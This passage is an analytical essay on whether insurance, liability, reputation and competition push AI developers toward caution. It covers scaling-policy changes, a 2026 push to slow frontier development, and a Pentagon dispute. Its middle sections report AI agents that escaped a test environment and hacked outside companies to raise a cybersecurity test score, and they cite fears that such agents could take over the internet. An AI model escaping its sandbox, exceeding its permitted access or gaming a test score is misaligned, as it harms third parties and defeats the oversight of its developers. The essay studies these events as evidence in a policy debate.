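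Other insurers want to avoid the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W.R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for several kinds of policy, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. AIG and Great American also sought regulators' permission for exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

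One reason is that many of an insurer's clients may depend on the same model. If 10,000 clients each have an independent 1% chance of a claim each year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will rarely see more than 130. If there is instead the same 1% chance each year that a flaw in a shared model hits them all, there may be no claims for decades and then 10,000 at once. The average number of claims is the same, but 10,000 at once could bankrupt the insurer.

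An insurance exclusion deters a company with large assets much more than one with little to lose. Suppose an agent would earn its owner $200,000 a year but has a 1% annual chance of causing $50 million of damage, an expected loss of $500,000. An uninsured company with $100 million would have to pay for all the damage, so it should leave the agent switched off. A company with $5 million can lose only that amount, an expected loss of $50,000, so it goes ahead, and if an accident happened, most of the victims' losses would go uncompensated.

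### What the summer's incidents did to reputations

Between July and September 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests, and in November one of them, Anthropic, completed a record share offering. The incidents evidently didn't make investors unwilling to fund the company, but they may have lowered its value. A 2% drop in the value of a trillion-dollar company would cost its owners $20 billion, but it wouldn't necessarily prevent a record offering.

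Anthropic had no public share price in the summer, so nobody can measure how much each disclosure would have lowered it. The incidents also affected several competitors at once, so a customer who left one in protest might have moved to another with the same problem. Investors may have valued Anthropic's openness, or reasoned that a model able to break into a company by accident must be very capable at other work.

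Research on other industries suggests why the damage might be small. In *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017), Armour, Mayer and Polo studied share prices after British authorities penalized financial firms. On average, a firm's value fell by almost nine times the penalty, but the reputational loss appeared only when the misconduct had hurt people who traded with the firm, such as customers and investors. People avoid a company that might cheat them, but they have less reason to avoid one that harmed a third party. Most of the organizations whose systems the models entered were third parties.

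The full consequences may not be known for years. By October the European Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions, according to Stanciuc. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a growing debate about who is responsible when a system causes harm during testing. A mild reaction also gives developers less reason to keep quiet than they would have if each disclosure drove customers away.

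### Harm that nobody sends a bill for

The rules and cases allow only rough guesses at φ for different kinds of harm:

| Harm | Likely source of pressure | Rough share the company bears |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot misleads a customer about a small sum | Complaints, small claims and publicity | Under 10% |
| A product injures or kills someone, and the cause is clear | Lawsuits and insurance | From 0% to well over 100%, often years later |
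| An agent destroys a business client's data | The contract with the client | Whatever the contract allows, often little |
| A model breaks into an outsider's systems during a test | Regulators and ordinary negligence law | Unclear, probably low so far |
| Small losses spread over millions of people | Almost none | Close to 0% |
| A disaster costs ten times what the company is worth | Lawsuits, up to bankruptcy | At most 10%, plus any insurance |

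Lawsuits, insurance and reputation do little to prevent small, widespread losses, because no victim loses enough to have a reason to act. If an AI help-desk agent wastes five minutes for each of two million people, and their time is worth $20 an hour, the total loss is about $3.3 million, but each person loses only $1.67. Few would complain, no insurer would receive a claim, and newspapers would have no striking case to report.

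When harm can't be traced to its cause, a company can end up paying for none of the harm it caused, or for more than it caused. Suppose fraudsters hijack 1,000 accounts, and the payment company's agent caused 300 of the cases while stolen passwords caused the rest. If nothing distinguishes the cases, each customer can show only a 30% chance that the agent was responsible. A court that requires more than 50% would reject every claim, so the company would pay nothing and φ would be zero. If the agent had caused 600, the same court could make the company pay for all 1,000. A company whose agent causes a minority of a common kind of harm therefore faces the least liability when it keeps poor records, unless the law requires logs and penalizes their absence.

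The right to sue can expire before slow harm is noticed. Under the Product Liability Directive, most claims expire ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A gradual loss of skill among workers who depend on AI might take that long to notice, and the directive doesn't cover that kind of damage. The managers responsible would probably have left by then, as Boeing's had before the first 737 MAX crash.

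A disaster could cause more damage than the company responsible can pay for. The directive lets governments set up schemes to compensate victims when the liable company is insolvent, preferably without public money. The industry could fund such a scheme, much as banks fund deposit insurance. This would help victims, but it would make developers more careful only if riskier ones had to pay more.

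## Can a leading AI developer hold back while its rivals do not?

The payment company buys its agent's model from a frontier developer, so the developer controls some of the most important limits. It decides how hard to train the model, which tests to finish before release, and how soon to start on the next one. Taking longer over any of these may let a rival get ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down what they will do if their rivals are less careful.

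### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise if rivals are careless

In 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites a "collective action problem". If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic replaced the pause with three commitments that depend on its competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models,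 defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models, or soon to have them, can show that they have contained the risk | Match or exceed their safety, and delay until it does |
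| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

These commitments do not cover a close race against a careless rival, which is where the 2013 race model predicts the least caution. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it no longer promises to pause in such a race. If it goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it must explain that reasoning in a risk report, which its board and a separate oversight trust must approve.

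Besides competition, Anthropic (2026) blamed the change on ambiguous tests, slow government action, and safeguards that no company could build alone. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong claim that they were safe, but the results did not prove them dangerous either. In a statement to Business Insider quoted by Firstpost, however, the company pointed to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but isn't wrong. He reports that many outsiders who follow the company believe it broke its word.

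This is strong written evidence for the race view, since a developer weakened a safety commitment and named competition as a reason. But Anthropic was preparing for a situation it said had not yet arisen. It had also introduced an earlier set of safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons, by itself and without undue burden. Competition seems to have weakened its promises about burdensome future precautions more than it weakened the manageable precautions already in place.

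OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that loosening would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

The condition about overall risk is stricter than it looks. Suppose OpenAI's model blocks 95% of attempts to misuse it, a rival's equally capable model blocks 40%, and attackers who fail with one model then try the other. They succeed 62% of the time. If OpenAI's model blocked only 41%, it would still be more protective than the rival's, but attackers would succeed 84% of the time, so OpenAI's own rule should forbid the change. OpenAI could loosen its safeguards this much only if the rival blocked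 almost nothing.

That calculation applies to people misusing a model. If the danger is a model acting harmfully on its own, a careless rival doesn't make OpenAI's model safer, and OpenAI would add to the total risk by loosening its safeguards. OpenAI also decides whether its own conditions hold, so under pressure it could choose the more convenient analysis.

### OpenAI slows down after an accident

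In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

Two weeks later, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, its framework requires it to halt development until it has specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI paused the work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements.

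OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's wider slowdown. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company said the new security measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

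OpenAI slowed down without any agreement from its rivals, so a leading developer can evidently do this alone for a few weeks. OpenAI released Astra in September and remained one of the leaders. But it slowed down after its own agents had attacked other companies, when carrying on as before would also have been risky for OpenAI. The episode is weak evidence about whether a developer would accept a six-month delay, or any delay before something went wrong.

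### The calls for a joint slowdown

Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called in June for a way to pause AI development, but only if several well-resourced labs in several countries agreed to stop "under the same conditions". In a petition published on July 28, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of the leading developers wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research.

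By early August the petition had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Their testimony is valuable because they have seen the pressure from inside, but it also gives them an excuse for not slowing down themselves. They asked for the ability to slow down later, which is a much smaller sacrifice for their employers than slowing down now.

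Critics replied that the signatories could just stop, as The AI Daily Brief recounts. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, partly agreed, writing that he would like labs to start designing coordination mechanisms before the government got involved. In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws also called on all frontier labs to set up a mutually agreed framework immediately, in a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published.

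About a week later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. And he feared that within 6–12 months, agents as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He proposed three steps:

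1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's only commitment that didn't depend on its rivals was to let in evaluators. This gives it less privacy but doesn't require it to train more slowly. Letting in evaluators could still make a later agreement easier to keep, because a developer is more likely to slow down if it can see that its rivals are doing the same. Amodei warned that some kinds of coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors.

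Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom on safety. Anthropic's strategy is to start a "race to the top", in which a successful and careful company pushes others to copy its precautions. His follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), describes how this works in hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

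There is some evidence for this. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one. But companies can also copy looser rules, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment left its rivals with a weaker standard to match. Another problem, which Amodei admits, is that the strategy works best for the leading company, and being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He argues that this is a bad trade if the precautions at the "top" are still inadequate.

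### How rivals replied

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the September essay. He said that shifting focus to safety would have a downside but would be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). xAI founder Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

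Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already taken a similar position on regulation. In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described Hassabis, Altman and Amodei as basically agreeing on a rough approach. By contrast, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented widely available superintelligence as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026).

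AI developers can more easily agree in principle to hold back than agree on a specific limit. In October, Altman explained to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would find it hard to get every developer to accept the same one. On November 30, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. A limit on intelligence and a limit on the speed of research would need different tests, and each would probably suit some companies better than others.

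### Who gains if everyone slows down

Some people suspect that the leading developers want a slowdown because it would protect their business. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic uses fear of AI to get rules that favor it (Fortune, 2026). *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that heavier regulation would entrench the company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, supports regulation and doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote his essay.

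The economics of model releases makes this suspicion reasonable. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser whom Willison (2026) quotes, points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $500 million a week for ten weeks, until a rival releases something better:

| What happens | Weeks at the frontier | Revenue | Profit |
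|---|---|---|---|
| No one delays | 10 | $5 billion | $2 billion |
| Only this company delays by six weeks | 4 | $2 billion | −$1 billion |
| Everyone delays by six weeks | 10 | $5 billion | $2 billion |

A company that delays a release alone makes a loss instead of a profit, but if its rivals delay too, it still makes the profit later. The company with the best model on sale does even better from a joint delay, because its model stays ahead for another six weeks. However, customers wait longer for better models, and a company that is catching up may run out of money.

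A leader would therefore favor a joint slowdown whether it feared a catastrophe or only wanted more profit. Its support for one reveals little about its motives, but selfish motives wouldn't make the slowdown less useful. Accepting rules that hurt its own position would reveal more. In his follow-up essay, Amodei opposes weakening developers' legal liability and wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, neither of which obviously helps a large developer.

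### What the developers did next

On November 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. At the earlier rate of about 14 points a year, a five-point rise would take more than four months, but this one took about two. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched the new record about a week later.

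METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. Outside evaluators can evidently correct a company's account of itself, but competition limits what the public can check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it could help other developers speed up.

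In an amended share prospectus on November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Its competitor commitments were written for this situation, and they would oblige it to delay if it had a clear lead. But Anthropic could hardly claim one with OpenAI so close behind.

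On November 30 it announced two voluntary measures. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company postponed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using that model for research on making future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the wait could grow over time.

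Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. Anthropic is willing to wait 14 days on its own, roughly a sixth to a quarter of what it would accept if its rivals had to do the same. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Over the six generations of models in his example, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

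Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests investors didn't see the measures as a disaster. But share prices move for many reasons, and the company had listed less than two weeks earlier.

### Why release dates don't show who slowed down

The November releases are weak evidence that nobody slowed down. Fable 5.2 came out three weeks before Anthropic announced its measures, and developers start work on a model long before they release it.

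Even the timing of later releases could mislead outsiders about whether a developer held back. Suppose a developer normally takes three months for the first stage of training and six more to finish, test and release the model. If AI tools cut those six months to three, a model started six weeks late would still come out seven and a half months after its planned start, instead of nine. Outsiders would see faster releases even though the developer had held back.

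A company can also appear slower than it is. If it keeps a finished model from customers while its own researchers use that model to build the next one, it releases models less often but its research speeds up. A waiting period on internal use could therefore matter more than a late release.

Evaluators would need to know several things to judge whether a developer has slowed down: when it started each training run, how much computing power it used to make models more capable, and how long it waited before using a new model in its own research. They would also need an estimate of how fast it could have gone. A developer could give embedded evaluators all of this without publishing it.

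### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

Anthropic also faced pressure from a customer, the Pentagon, in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that act without human oversight (Lee, 2026). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had said that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars". The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to exercise less control over its models, whereas people who think markets reward caution expect customers to demand more control over AI.

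Employees of rival companies wrote in a petition that the Pentagon was trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in", and that this would work only if none of them knew where the others stood. They asked their leaders to refuse the same demands.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages military contractors from using its models. OpenAI soon agreed to supply the Pentagon with models for all lawful uses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the agreement also contained protections against domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. OpenAI therefore kept some limits, but it accepted terms that relied more on existing law.

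In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

A leading developer can turn down a powerful customer and survive. Anthropic completed its record share offering despite the dispute, and the government kept working with it. In June the Council on Foreign Relations described reports that Anthropic had engineers at the National Security Agency working on offensive cyber operations. But one company can't keep AI from being used for a particular purpose if a rival is willing to supply it.

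The appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. A developer needs some of that ability to correct a model that misbehaves after delivery. If other large customers share the government's view, developers will have a commercial reason to give up control of their models after selling them.
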